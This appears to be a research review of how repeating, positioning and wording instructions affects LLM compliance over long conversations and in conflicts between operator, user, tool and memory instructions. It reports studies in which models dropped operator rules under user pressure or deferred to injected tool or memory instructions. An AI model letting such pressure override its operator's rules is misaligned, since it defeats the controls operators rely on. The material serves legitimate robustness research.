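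A different prompt format brought compliance back to 90–100%. It opened with "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and the rule, then gave the task, and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." That closing reminder doesn't repeat the rule, and it wasn't the only change. The new format also added emphasis, put the rule in a standard wording and dropped the original writing task, so the model had one task instead of two. With a trivia question, replies averaged 248 tokens instead of 558. The lighter workload alone might explain why compliance often ended up higher than it was before Mittal added any second task.

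Mittal tested the reminder by itself in a smaller experiment, with up to five rules and up to three arithmetic problems in each prompt. The reminder raised the share of replies that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama and 1.7 in DeepSeek. Each figure compares 120 prompts with a reminder against 120 without, so even the largest gain amounts to about seven prompts. In individual combinations of ten prompts, the effect ranged from a loss of 30 points to a gain of about 25. The full package had produced an average gain of 13 to 18 points, so most of that gain probably came from something other than the reminder. However, a general reminder may also work less well when it has to cover several rules.

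The kind of rule also mattered. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's compliance with rules about how the reply must end fell 50 points, while compliance with bans on particular words held up in all three models. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, whereas an ending is due only once, after the model has written a lot of other text. Mittal tested each kind of rule with only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. "Never quote prices" falls in between, because it is a ban but matters only when a customer's question touches on prices.

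### Position and wording

Repeating an instruction also puts it in a new position, and models differ in which positions they follow most reliably. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, gave seven models lists of up to 20 requirements, in shuffled order, for texts such as marketing emails. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early requirements more reliably. Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on late ones, although for Gemini and Claude compliance peaked at the 19th position and dropped sharply at the 20th.

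The preference for early items may be partly an artefact. Only long lists have a 15th or 20th item, and nearly all the models did worse on long lists, so the averages for late positions come entirely from harder prompts. Some models favoured late items despite this bias, which makes their recency effect more convincing. If these patterns carry over to conversations, restating an instruction near the end would help Claude 3.7 Sonnet through its position alone but might do little for a Llama model. A developer who tested only one of these models could easily attribute the result to the number of copies instead of their position.

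Wording can matter more than either. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for answers of an exact length. The models complied 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 36.7% of the time with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". The researchers describe the second version as placing the target later, but it only moves the target within the sentence, and it also changes the other words. The 18.2-point drop is therefore weak evidence about where in a prompt an instruction should go.

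It is still a useful comparison, because it is about six times Lavrenko's average gain from a second copy. Such differences can occur even when people agree that two wordings mean the same thing. All five of Zhan and colleagues' human judges read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as a demand for exactly N words, but compliance was 12 points lower than with the plain version. When a developer restates a rule in new words and the model does better, the new wording may be the cause, so only a word-for-word copy isolates the effect of repetition.

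### What changes when there is a rival

When a single prompt contains no conflicting instructions, a repeated instruction competes mainly with the task itself. In Lavrenko's experiment, the models answered 60.21% of the medical questions correctly with either one or two copies of the instruction, so the second copy didn't hurt their performance on the task. In Mittal's experiment, models did worse at arithmetic when the prompt included an emphasised formatting rule. On single problems, the rule lowered Llama's accuracy from 94% to 83% and o4-mini's from 93% to 86%. But Mittal reports no accuracy for the same rule without the emphasis, so the drop may come from having any rule at all.

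Neither result is much evidence about whether repetition gives an instruction priority. If a second copy of "never quote prices" made the broadband assistant refuse a plain request for a price slightly more often, the model might have processed the rule more accurately or given it more weight than other instructions. We could distinguish these explanations only by testing a conflict between instructions, such as the one over the March bill.

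## Experiments over many turns: a rule stated once against a rule restated

Restating a rule can restore its effect only if that effect has weakened, so the possible benefit depends on how far models drift from a rule that isn't repeated. Recent measurements of this drift range from a few percentage points over a coding session to the almost complete loss of a role the model was supposed to play.

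### How much recent models drift

The steepest recent decline was in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a role-play study in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD symptoms telling a friend about a day at school. The system prompt described the symptoms. After every four turns, a panel of the same four models rated those turns for 18 symptoms on a scale from 0 to 3, without seeing the persona. When nobody repeated the persona, the average total fell from 27.5 in the first four turns to 7.6 in the last four of the 28-turn conversation. By then the average symptom scored 0.4, between "never" and "occasionally". Some of this decline may not be drift in the usual sense, because a student who has already described losing the homework has less reason to mention it again twenty turns later.

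Coding agents seem to drift much less. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent reads a file of standing instructions when a session starts, and one line told it to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session. If compliance started at 95%, a steady decline at that rate would bring it to 89% by the sixteenth function.

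Much of the actual decline came within the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not predicted it. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference, and neither did moving the instruction within it. The choice of task mattered far more, with two tasks differing by 26 percentage points.

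Smaller models' compliance with instructions falls more over a conversation. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which the user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. The model followed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65% of those in force at the eighth. The number of rules could grow during the conversation, so the model sometimes had more to track by the end.

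### A restatement that lasts for one reply

The persona study compared three kinds of message for countering the drift. A full restatement repeated the whole persona description. A two-sentence reminder told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and reflect it naturally. For a correction, a separate monitoring model identified which symptoms the student was showing too little or too much and explained how to adjust them in the current conversation.

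On the fixed schedule, the software sent a message after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the drift-triggered schedule, it checked the ratings from turn 8 onwards and sent a message whenever the total had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. The study ran 200 conversations in each of six conditions, one of which had no messages, for a total of 1,200.

| Message | Schedule | Score in first four turns | Score in last four turns | Reduction in drift rate |
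|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full restatement | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full restatement | Drift-triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | Drift-triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Correction | Drift-triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The researchers measured the drift rate only from turn 8, because no message could have an effect before then. Without any messages, the score had already fallen roughly eight points by that turn, so even the correction, which nearly stopped the later drift, left the score well below its starting value.

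The software inserted each message as user text beginning with "System:" and deleted it after one reply, so the context never held more than two copies of the persona. The benefit therefore comes from recency rather than accumulated copies. The reminder, which didn't contain the persona, still had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a full restatement.

The effect also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points from one rating to the next when a full restatement came in between, and fell by 5.2 points when none did. The second figure includes the steep early decline, so it exaggerates the contrast. In a stricter test of each rating separately, the fixed restatements made a significant difference only in the four turns right after a message.

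Placing a complete copy of the persona next to the reply did not bring the behaviour close to its original level, as it should have if attention dilution fully explained the drift. Part of the reason is that each rating covered two of the student's replies, and only one of them was generated with that copy in the context. The context also contained many of the model's own milder replies, which may have served as examples of how the student talks.

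#### Five messages against three

In a follow-up, the researchers ran another 400 conversations on a fixed schedule with five messages instead of three, adding one after turn 12 and one after turn 20. The average decline per rating was 2.12 points with full restatements, compared with 2.19 before, and 2.40 with reminders, compared with 2.66 before.

The largest difference came in turns 21 to 24, when only the conversations on the five-message schedule had just received a message. They scored higher than the other group by 4.6 points with restatements and 3.4 points with reminders. In the last four turns, both groups had just received a message, and the scores were 13.6 and 13.2 with restatements and 12.2 and 10.9 with reminders. The two additional messages therefore seem to have had little effect once the software had deleted them.

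This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing restatement every turn with restatement every few turns, but it can't isolate the effect of frequency. The researchers generated the two sets of conversations separately and reported no significance tests on the difference. The additional messages also arrived at different points in the conversation, so number and timing changed together. In addition, the five messages were never five copies of the rule. The drift-triggered schedule sent a median of four full restatements instead of three without a significant improvement, which is another hint that sending more messages helps little.

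None of the averages in the persona study ended above its starting value, so the study shows only partial retention. The researchers did not assess whether the messages made the student's talk unnatural or stereotyped, which is how overreach would appear in a role-play.

The success of the correction suggests that the content of a message matters more than how often the model sees it. A broadband company could try the same approach by having its software write "your last reply gave a price; do not give another" after a lapse, instead of repeating the price rule after every message. But the comparison gave the correction an advantage, because the monitoring model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated, so its corrections partly targeted what was being measured. The correction also came with a fresh analysis of the recent conversation, and the researchers didn't test which part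 helped.

### The equilibrium model

Dongre and colleagues, who argue that drift levels off, describe it with a simple equation. If $D_t$ is a model's divergence from GPT-4.1 at turn $t$, then

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g$ is the systematic change from one turn to the next, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g$ pushes high values down and low values up, the divergence settles around a level $D^*$ at which the pushes cancel out.

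Under this equation, more frequent reminders help more, but at any given frequency the benefit levels off. Suppose that at each turn $g$ closes a fraction $r$ of the gap to $D^*$, whether the divergence is above or below it. Then $g$ limits drift but also undoes the effect of a reminder. In the long run, a reminder of strength $\delta$ at every turn lowers the average divergence by $\delta/r$, and one every $m$ turns lowers it by $\delta/(mr)$. With $\delta = 2$ and $r = 0.5$, the reduction is 4 for a reminder at every turn and 0.8 for one at every fifth turn. The equation has no term for copies that remain in the context, so we can't use it to determine whether accumulated copies add anything.

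To test the model, Dongre and colleagues gave chatbots a rewriting task with fixed rules: exactly three bullet points, an academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules, such as asking for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted the line $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t$, where $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$ and $\Delta D_t$ is its change, and took $-a/b$ as the equilibrium. The slope $b$ was negative for every chatbot, which they interpret as evidence of a restoring force.

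That interpretation is doubtful. If the divergence at each turn were a random draw around a constant average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about $-1$. Three of the six slopes lie between $-0.96$ and $-1.05$. These slopes are good evidence that divergence didn't keep growing, but not that anything was pulling it back. The steepest slope, $-2.44$ for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, doesn't fit the theory. With that slope, each gap from the equilibrium would be followed by one 44% larger on the opposite side, so the divergence would never settle.

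The reminders at turns 3 and 6 also had mixed effects. The estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 in Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 in the 70-billion-parameter version, although the paper describes a consistent decrease. This task did set a restated rule against rival instructions, but Dongre and colleagues measured distance from GPT-4.1's predictions, not how often each instruction prevailed, so the figures can't establish a gain in priority. The one conversation they print in part shows retention rather than priority, because Llama-3.1-8B kept to the word limit at first, exceeded it at the second and third turns, and returned to it after a reminder at the fourth.

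In a second task, the models played customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence fell by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well each reply suited the customer's goal and character on a five-point scale, and its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

Without reminders, those ratings had stayed level or improved slightly over the conversation, so retention alone doesn't explain the gain from reminders. The gain doesn't show outsized weight either, because pursuing the goal was the whole task and the models didn't neglect any other instruction to do it. The models may have processed the goal better the second time, as they sometimes do when a single prompt repeats an instruction.

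### Restating in every turn

The clearest comparison between stating an instruction once and restating it every turn is in an appendix to *DIAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, to work a given concept, such as characters from superhero stories, into its answers. They then gave it ten requests in one conversation, keeping every answer in the context. Two other models rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

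When the instruction appeared only in the first user message, the score fell from 1.44 at the first turn to 0.64 at the second and 0.20 at the tenth. Without any instruction it would have been about 0.16, so by the tenth turn the instruction had almost no effect. When the instruction appeared in every user message, the score at the tenth turn was 1.27.

By then the context held ten copies, the last of them in the message the model was answering. The score was still 12% below its first-turn value and well below the top of the scale. If extra copies do add weight, they didn't add enough here to offset whatever was lowering the score. When the researchers also strengthened the instruction inside the network at every token, the tenth-turn score was higher, at 1.62.

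Restating the instruction didn't seem to keep the model from answering the requests. The researchers combined the concept score with ratings for fluency and for answering the request, and at the tenth turn this overall score was 1.34 with restating and 0.25 without. This is a limited test of whether restating makes a model apply an instruction where it doesn't belong, because this instruction applied to every answer.

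Dilution probably doesn't explain the sudden drop at the second turn, since only one exchange had taken place. The model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first request, which is a reasonable reading when a user attaches it to one question and then asks another. If so, repeating the instruction added the information that it also applied to the next question. The scope of a rule in a system prompt is normally clear from the start, so this experiment probably overstates what the broadband company would gain by restating its price rule.

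#### Earlier replies as examples

In the *DIAL* experiment, the model wrote the whole conversation, so a restatement could help in two ways, by influencing the next reply directly and by leaving a better example in the history for later ones. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, separated these effects by scripting the earlier replies. Their test, VerIFY, contains 28 instructions that a program can check, such as "Respond using bullet points", in conversations of up to 50 turns. They ran it on two Gemma and two Llama models from 2024, so the compliance figures are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison between conditions is still useful.

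In one version of each conversation, every earlier reply followed the instruction. In another, every earlier reply broke it, and in a third, the researchers left the replies unchanged. They then placed the instruction either in the first user message only or in every user message.

Compliance depended more on the earlier replies than on how many times the instruction appeared. The two smaller models complied after a history of compliant replies even when the conversation contained no instruction. The two larger models depended more on the instruction. All four did best with a compliant history and an instruction in every message. Even with the replies held constant, this comparison can't separate the effect of frequency from that of recency, and neither can the *DIAL* experiment.

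These results suggest that restating a rule early could prevent a first lapse from becoming a pattern. Robinette and colleagues tested ways to repair such a lapse. They scripted a conversation in which the model followed the instruction until five turns before the end, then inserted one reply that broke it. In one condition, the software repeated the instruction in the next user message whenever it detected a lapse. In another, it replaced the whole conversation with a summary, followed by the instruction and the next question. The table gives compliance at the last turn for Gemma 2 27B.

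| Length of conversation | No repair | Instruction repeated after a lapse | Conversation replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 74% | 79% | 79% |
| 25 turns | 34% | 78% | 80% |
| 50 turns | 32% | 76% | 79% |

Repeating the instruction made long conversations about as reliable as short ones. The gain was largest for instructions on style, such as the use of bullet points. Without repetition, compliance with these instructions fell from 84% in 10-turn conversations to 2% in 50-turn ones, but with repetition it was 88% at 50 turns.

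The summary did just as well, although it shortened the history instead of adding copies of the instruction. A recent statement of the instruction, without much other text before it, was apparently enough. The summary also removed the exact wording of the faulty reply, which may have helped separately. The smaller Gemma 7B gained much less from either method. Repetition raised its average compliance from 57% to 63%, and summarising raised it to 61%.

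### Withdrawn rules and forbidden words

A model can also keep following a restated rule after it no longer applies. In Varshney and Yadav's conversations, the user might ask for replies entirely in capital letters and later drop the request. If the model kept following a withdrawn rule, the researchers counted this as a relapse, which is a form of overreach. They left out rules that an ordinary reply would often satisfy by accident.

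In one condition, software sent Llama-3.1-8B a list of the rules currently in force with every request. Compliance rose from 80% to 88%, and the share of conversations without an error rose from 29% to 39%. Relapse, in which the model follows an old rule, went from 13% to 15%, well within the margin of error. In a second set of conversations, compliance rose to 89%, matching the model's first-turn compliance in similar conversations, and relapse fell from 11% to 8%.

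When Varshney and Yadav trained the model on single prompts with checkable constraints, compliance rose from 80% to 85%, but relapse also rose, from 13% to 16%. Training a model to follow rules more reliably can therefore also make it more likely to follow rules that the user has cancelled. The list may have avoided this because it strengthened only the rules that still applied.

When the list also named the withdrawn rules, under a heading that told the model not to follow them, relapse rose to 38%, nearly three times the rate without any list. Compliance with the current rules was about the same as with the shorter list. Mentioning a cancelled rule seems to have prompted the model to follow it, even though the list prohibited it. Of all the results here, this is the closest to measured overreach from repetition, but the repeated instruction was to ignore the withdrawn rules, so the model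 was not giving that instruction too much weight.

Robinette and colleagues found a similar problem with forbidden words. Some of their instructions gave the model a password and told it never to use that word. After a lapse, one of their repair methods sent the model an explanation of the mistake, a corrected reply and the instruction again. In 10-turn conversations, this lowered Gemma 7B's compliance with security and safety instructions from 61% to 44%, which they attribute to repeated exposure to the forbidden words. Repeating the instruction alone left compliance almost unchanged at 60%. The larger Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with the longer message than with no repair. Repeating a ban that names the forbidden word is therefore risky with a small model, particularly with added explanation. "Never quote prices" is safer in this respect because it contains no actual price.

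Keeping such a list current requires software that tracks what the user has changed. When Varshney and Yadav asked Llama-3.1-8B to write its own list before each answer, the list was correct only 0.3% of the time, and compliance with the current rules fell from 79% to 59%.

If the broadband company's software keeps every restatement of the price rule, the context may still contain twenty copies when the company lifts the rule for one customer. A note that the rule no longer applies would mention it again. With a small model, it would probably be better to delete the old copies and list only the rules still in force. Varshney and Yadav did not test leftover copies in the history, so we can only guess how strongly twenty of them would push the model to keep following the rule.

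## When instructions conflict: position, role and number of copies

To measure whether repeating an instruction gives it priority, we need a second instruction that conflicts with it. Which one the model follows depends heavily on each instruction's position in the context and the role of the message that contains it. Repeating an instruction can change both its position and its role, so we need to know how large those effects are before attributing any gain to the number of copies.

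### The same words in different places

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured these effects separately with a benchmark called WhoWins. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five short instructions that no reply can satisfy all at once. In one scenario, the model has to write structured data, and each instruction specifies a different capitalisation style for the field names.

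The instructions come from five sources. The operator's policy and a configuration file both appear in the system message, or in the developer message for gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. The other three are the user, a tool result, and a note supposedly saved in an earlier session, which appears as a labelled user message.

WhoWins kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. It tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. A program scored all 1,887,356 replies by checking which instruction each followed. Unless stated otherwise, the WhoWins percentages below are shares of "decided" replies, those that followed one of the competing instructions.

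At most 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged, so a user would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

### First in a message, last in a conversation

When the user's instruction and the saved note were in the same message, the model followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, it followed the first 23% to 63% of the time, and the later one had the advantage in 16 of the 26 configurations. When both lines were in the system message, the first again had the advantage, as in a shared user message, and the model followed the second 11% to 36% of the time.

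Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a later message should override an earlier one of equal rank. Qwen 3 mostly behaved that way, but OpenAI's own gpt-oss models followed the earlier message 53% of the time. That rule doesn't cover two conflicting lines within one message, where every configuration followed the first more often. If the broadband company's system prompt lists "never quote prices" above "explain every charge on the customer's bill", the model may follow the price rule only because it comes first.

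In Qwen 3, the later of two conflicting instructions had a win rate 17 to 29 points lower when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may treat an instruction after the task as a correction to it. This would favour restating a rule after the customer's question instead of before it, at least as a separate message. The researchers didn't test a rule placed after the question in the same message, because whenever instructions and the task shared a message, the task came last.

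### How much the system role protects a rule

Under the instruction hierarchy, the operator's instruction should override those from the user, the tool result and the saved note, regardless of its position. The results differed greatly between model families.

| Model family | Later line wins when neither is the operator's | Operator's line wins when it comes first | Operator's line wins when it comes last |
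|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% | 33–69% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% | Not possible |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% | 88% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the task always came at the end. Qwen 3.5's chat format rejects a system message that isn't first, so the researchers couldn't run that condition on the model.

In Qwen 3, an operator's line at the start did worse than an ordinary instruction in an early position, which won 11% to 31% of the time. In gpt-oss it did clearly better. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, then user messages, which probably explains much of the difference, but the families also differ in chat format and in the software that ran them. The gpt-oss figures also overstate how well an operator's line would do in practice, because these models often asked for more information instead of acting.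 The larger gpt-oss model followed an operator's line at the start in 51% of all usable replies, and the smaller one in 35%.

Moving a single copy of the operator's line from the start to the end raised its win rate by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points in gpt-oss. A study that compared a rule stated once in the system prompt with the same rule restated every turn could therefore find a gain of this size even if only the last copy had any effect. The gain alone also doesn't show that the line gets too much weight, since the operator's line is supposed to win.

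These short trials used one-line instructions. When Laddha and colleagues put the instructions in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, the operator's line at the start lost 15 to 30 points in gpt-oss. They suggest that a policy in the middle of a long prompt may be weaker than one alone at the top. Among the other sources, the later line now had the advantage in 25 of the 26 configurations. Recency may therefore matter more in real applications than in the short trials, although the added text also mentioned other documents and approvals, which could have affected the results.

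#### A copy in the user's turn

Laddha and colleagues tested how much weight an operator's rule loses when it arrives as user text. They sent the rule either in its proper role or as a user message with the same label and text.

In gpt-oss, the operator's line won 88% of the time when it came last in the developer role, but only 54% to 63% when it came last as labelled user text. Moving the labelled version from the start to the end lowered its win rate by 2 to 16 points. Coming last therefore helped the line only when it stayed in the developer role. A developer using gpt-oss who pastes "never quote prices" after each customer message as user text may get little benefit when the customer is pushing for a price.

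In Qwen 3, the role made much less difference at the end of the context. When labelled user text came last, the model followed it 43% to 68% of the time, about as often as it followed a real system message in the same place.

One result seems to reverse the hierarchy. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, an operator's instruction at the start took precedence 6 to 49 points less often as a system or developer message than as labelled user text, in all 26 configurations. But the chat formats also put the descriptions of the available tools into the system or developer turn, so the test changed the instruction's position relative to those descriptions as well as its role. The drop disappeared in tasks about output format, which offered no task tools, and gpt-oss did 11 to 14 points better there with the actual system or developer role. The tool descriptions may therefore be the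 cause of the drop.

Role can also matter without a conflict. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models a block of up to 160 checkable rules for writing an essay, either in the system prompt or in the user's turn. With 160 rules, moving the block to the user's turn raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It lowered the share by 8.7 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points in a smaller Qwen model, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. Three of these changes are larger than the average gain of 3 points from a second copy in Lavrenko's medical prompts. A developer who restates a rule in a different role could easily mistake an effect of the role for an effect of repetition, and whether that effect helps or hurts would depend on the model.

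### Stating which instruction wins

An operator can also tell the model directly which instruction takes precedence. In one WhoWins test, every instruction carried a priority number, and the system message said that lower numbers take precedence. The smallest Qwen models followed this rule barely more than half the time. Among replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions, Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 76% without reasoning and 95% with it. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning did best, at 98.5%, or 87% if replies that followed neither instruction count as failures.

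*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a related approach in a more realistic setting. Twelve models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and the larger gpt-oss model, worked as a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt contained an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others and took longer to deliver. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten models complied every time.

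Compliance was much lower when the system prompt only reported that the regulation existed and that a violation carried a small fine and was unlikely to be caught. If the employee then added a single sentence saying the delivery was urgent, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model. This is only partly a failure of the hierarchy, because the softer wording didn't quite order the model to follow the regulation.

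The researchers then added a sentence telling the assistant to follow all applicable laws and regulations "regardless of user request". Across nine kinds of pressure from employees, with no fine or a small one, this sentence raised average compliance by 76 points in Grok 4.1 Fast and 54 in Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 7 in GLM 4.7 Flash. When the employee claimed urgency and the fine was small, only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely, and three models stayed at zero compliance.

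The added sentence makes following the regulation an explicit duty and ranks it above the user's wishes. A second copy of the regulation would do neither. The experiment didn't test a second copy, so we can't compare the two directly. But gains this large from one sentence suggest that developers should state a rule's priority before they try repeating the rule.

### When several sources ask for the same thing

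WhoWins also includes trials in which two or more sources give identically worded instructions that conflict with those from one or two other sources. Of its tests, these come closest to varying the number of copies. Laddha and colleagues first used two-way conflicts to estimate how likely each source was to win in each position. They then added up the chances of the larger group's members to predict how often that group's option would win.

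Suppose three sources ask for three different things, and the model follows the first in 10% of cases, the second in 30% and the third in 60%. If two of them instead ask for the same thing, and their agreement adds nothing beyond their separate chances, the model should choose the shared option 40% of the time when the first and second agree, 70% when the first and third agree, and 90% when the second and third agree.

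The results were close to this kind of prediction. The larger group's average predicted win rate was 68% to 69%, depending on the configuration, and its actual rate was 66% to 75%, with differences from −2.7 to +6.9 points. More backers therefore help an option, but their agreement adds little or no further advantage. If every usable reply counts, the larger group did worse than predicted in most configurations, by up to 12.5 points, because these trials ended without a clear winner more often than expected.

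This match is less informative than it looks. The three predictions in the example would average 67% whatever the starting chances, because each source belongs to the agreeing pair in two of the three cases. A model that always obeyed the last line would also follow the larger group two-thirds of the time, because the larger group has the last line that often. The figures do count against a model that takes a vote, which would follow the larger group nearly every time, and against one that merges duplicates and then picks one of the two options at random, which would follow the larger group only half the time.

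The remaining possibilities have very different consequences for a rule restated every turn. If the model were equally likely to follow any copy of either rule, twenty-one copies of the price rule would beat one copy of the bill rule about 95% of the time. If the model follows whichever rule comes last, two copies do as well as twenty-one. We can't tell which case holds from the averages that Laddha and colleagues report, because those averages mix trials in which the larger group had the last line with trials in which it didn't.

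The agreeing instructions in WhoWins also came from different sources. If the operator, the user and a saved note all specify the same file format, that is some evidence that the format is right. One source repeating itself gives a model less reason to comply, and WhoWins doesn't test that case. Similarly, a factual claim should count for more when several independent sources make it than when one source repeats it.

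### Mentioning an old value again

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied conflicts between a user's current and earlier preferences. In their dialogues, a user states a preference, such as gluten-free meals, and later changes it one or more times. The model is then asked for the current preference. Sometimes, shortly before the question, the user again mentions the preference that the current one replaced.

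That one extra mention usually led Qwen2.5-7B to answer with an old preference. The model did so in 75.5% to 94.5% of dialogues with the mention, depending on how recently the user had changed another preference. Without the mention, it did so in 16% of dialogues where the user had changed another preference shortly before the question. Nearly all the wrong answers named the preference that the user had mentioned again.

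The extra mention adds a copy and puts the old value closer to the question, but it can also sound like a change of mind. To separate these effects, Guo and colleagues replaced the ambiguous mention with either one describing the preference as an earlier choice and "no longer current" or neutral text with the same number of words. The table shows the share of 600 dialogues in which each model answered with an old preference.

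| Message near the question | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Old preference, ambiguous wording | 84.8% | 19.0% |
| Old preference, marked as out of date | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral text | 17.0% | 2.8% |

Most of the effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the user had not returned to the old preference. In Qwen, an ambiguous mention of the old preference raised old-preference answers by 68 points over neutral text, while a mention that explicitly called it outdated raised them by 8.5. In GPT-4o, the outdated mention produced fewer such answers than neutral text did. Varshney and Yadav found a different result with Llama-3.1-8B, which followed cancelled rules more often when a list named them as cancelled. A larger model may be better at using the information that an instruction no longer applies.

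#### Is a second mention a new instruction?

If someone switches from gluten-free to Mediterranean food and then talks about wanting gluten-free meals again, the natural conclusion is that they have switched back. The researchers count this conclusion as wrong when a model draws it, but a human assistant might well do the same. The 84.8% figure therefore greatly overstates how much weight Qwen gives to repetition itself.

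Part of the effect can't be explained as a sensible reading of the conversation, though. In another test, Guo and colleagues marked the old preference as out of date in every dialogue, asked explicitly for the latest update, and changed only the position of the outdated mention. Qwen gave an old preference 14.8% of the time when that mention came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it came 2 to 8 messages before. The number of mentions was the same, so this is a recency effect, and nothing in the wording justified it. GPT-4o never gave an old preference in either position.

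Qwen did no better when the question explained that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates but the mentions themselves stayed ambiguous. It gave an old preference 87.3% of the time, slightly more than before. The same explanation lowered GPT-4o's rate from 19.0% to 8.8%. Qwen, the smaller model, improved only when the repeated text itself was labeled.

The broadband company runs into the same problem when its software repeats "never quote prices" after the company has made an exception for one customer. If nothing shows that the repeat was automatic, the model may reasonably conclude that the company has withdrawn the exception. The results for preferences suggest labelling the repeated text, for example with "standing rule from the start of this chat; later exceptions still apply". None of these experiments tested such a label on an operator's rules, where the model also has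 to decide whose instruction counts for more.

#### Restating the current value

Repeating the current preference also made models more likely to use it. In a separate comparison on the same kind of dialogue, Guo and colleagues had software identify the current preference and insert it as an assistant message just before the question. Accuracy rose from 5% to 98% in Mistral-7B, from 38% to 88% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. One recent, correct statement was often enough for the models to answer correctly despite several old values and, in half the dialogues, a recent mention of one of them.

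The models' internal state still contained the current preference before this reminder. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave an old answer, a simple classifier applied to their internal state still assigned the current value a probability of more than 80% on average. The reminder therefore seems to have helped the models select information they already had. The researchers explain the failures with a one-layer model much like the attention formula, in which every old value left in the context takes some probability from the current one.

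Newer models seem less affected by that competition. In a harder test, an identifier changed 256 times and the user then mentioned one of the old ones, marked as obsolete. GPT-4o, allowed a sentence of reasoning, gave an old identifier in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. The 256 old identifiers were all different, so the test measured competition from many old values rather than from many copies of one. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a current reasoning model would respond to a repeated old value as Qwen2.5-7B did.

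Newer models did fail when they had to work out the current state from a long chain of dependent changes. On warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both got all 40 right when given the resulting state. A single up-to-date statement therefore helps even strong models, although here it saves them a difficult calculation rather than adding weight to an instruction.

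### The model's own replies as repetition

When a user makes the same improper request twice, the context contains both copies and usually a reply in which the model gave in. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied such conversations with a version of Llama-3.1-8B specially trained to tell roles apart. The system prompt set rules for the format of a reply, and the user contradicted them either in an earlier turn only or in both the earlier and the current turn. The model followed the system prompt least often when the user contradicted it twice.

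The comparison doesn't establish that repetition gave the user's request more weight, though it may have. When only the earlier turn contained a contradiction, the task was easier anyway because the current request didn't conflict with the system prompt. Average compliance in conflicts also moved in opposite directions for the two models, falling from 27% in single-turn conversations to 13% in longer ones for the specially trained model but rising from 15% to 31% for the ordinary version of Llama. The longer conversations include the easier cases, which may account for some of that rise.

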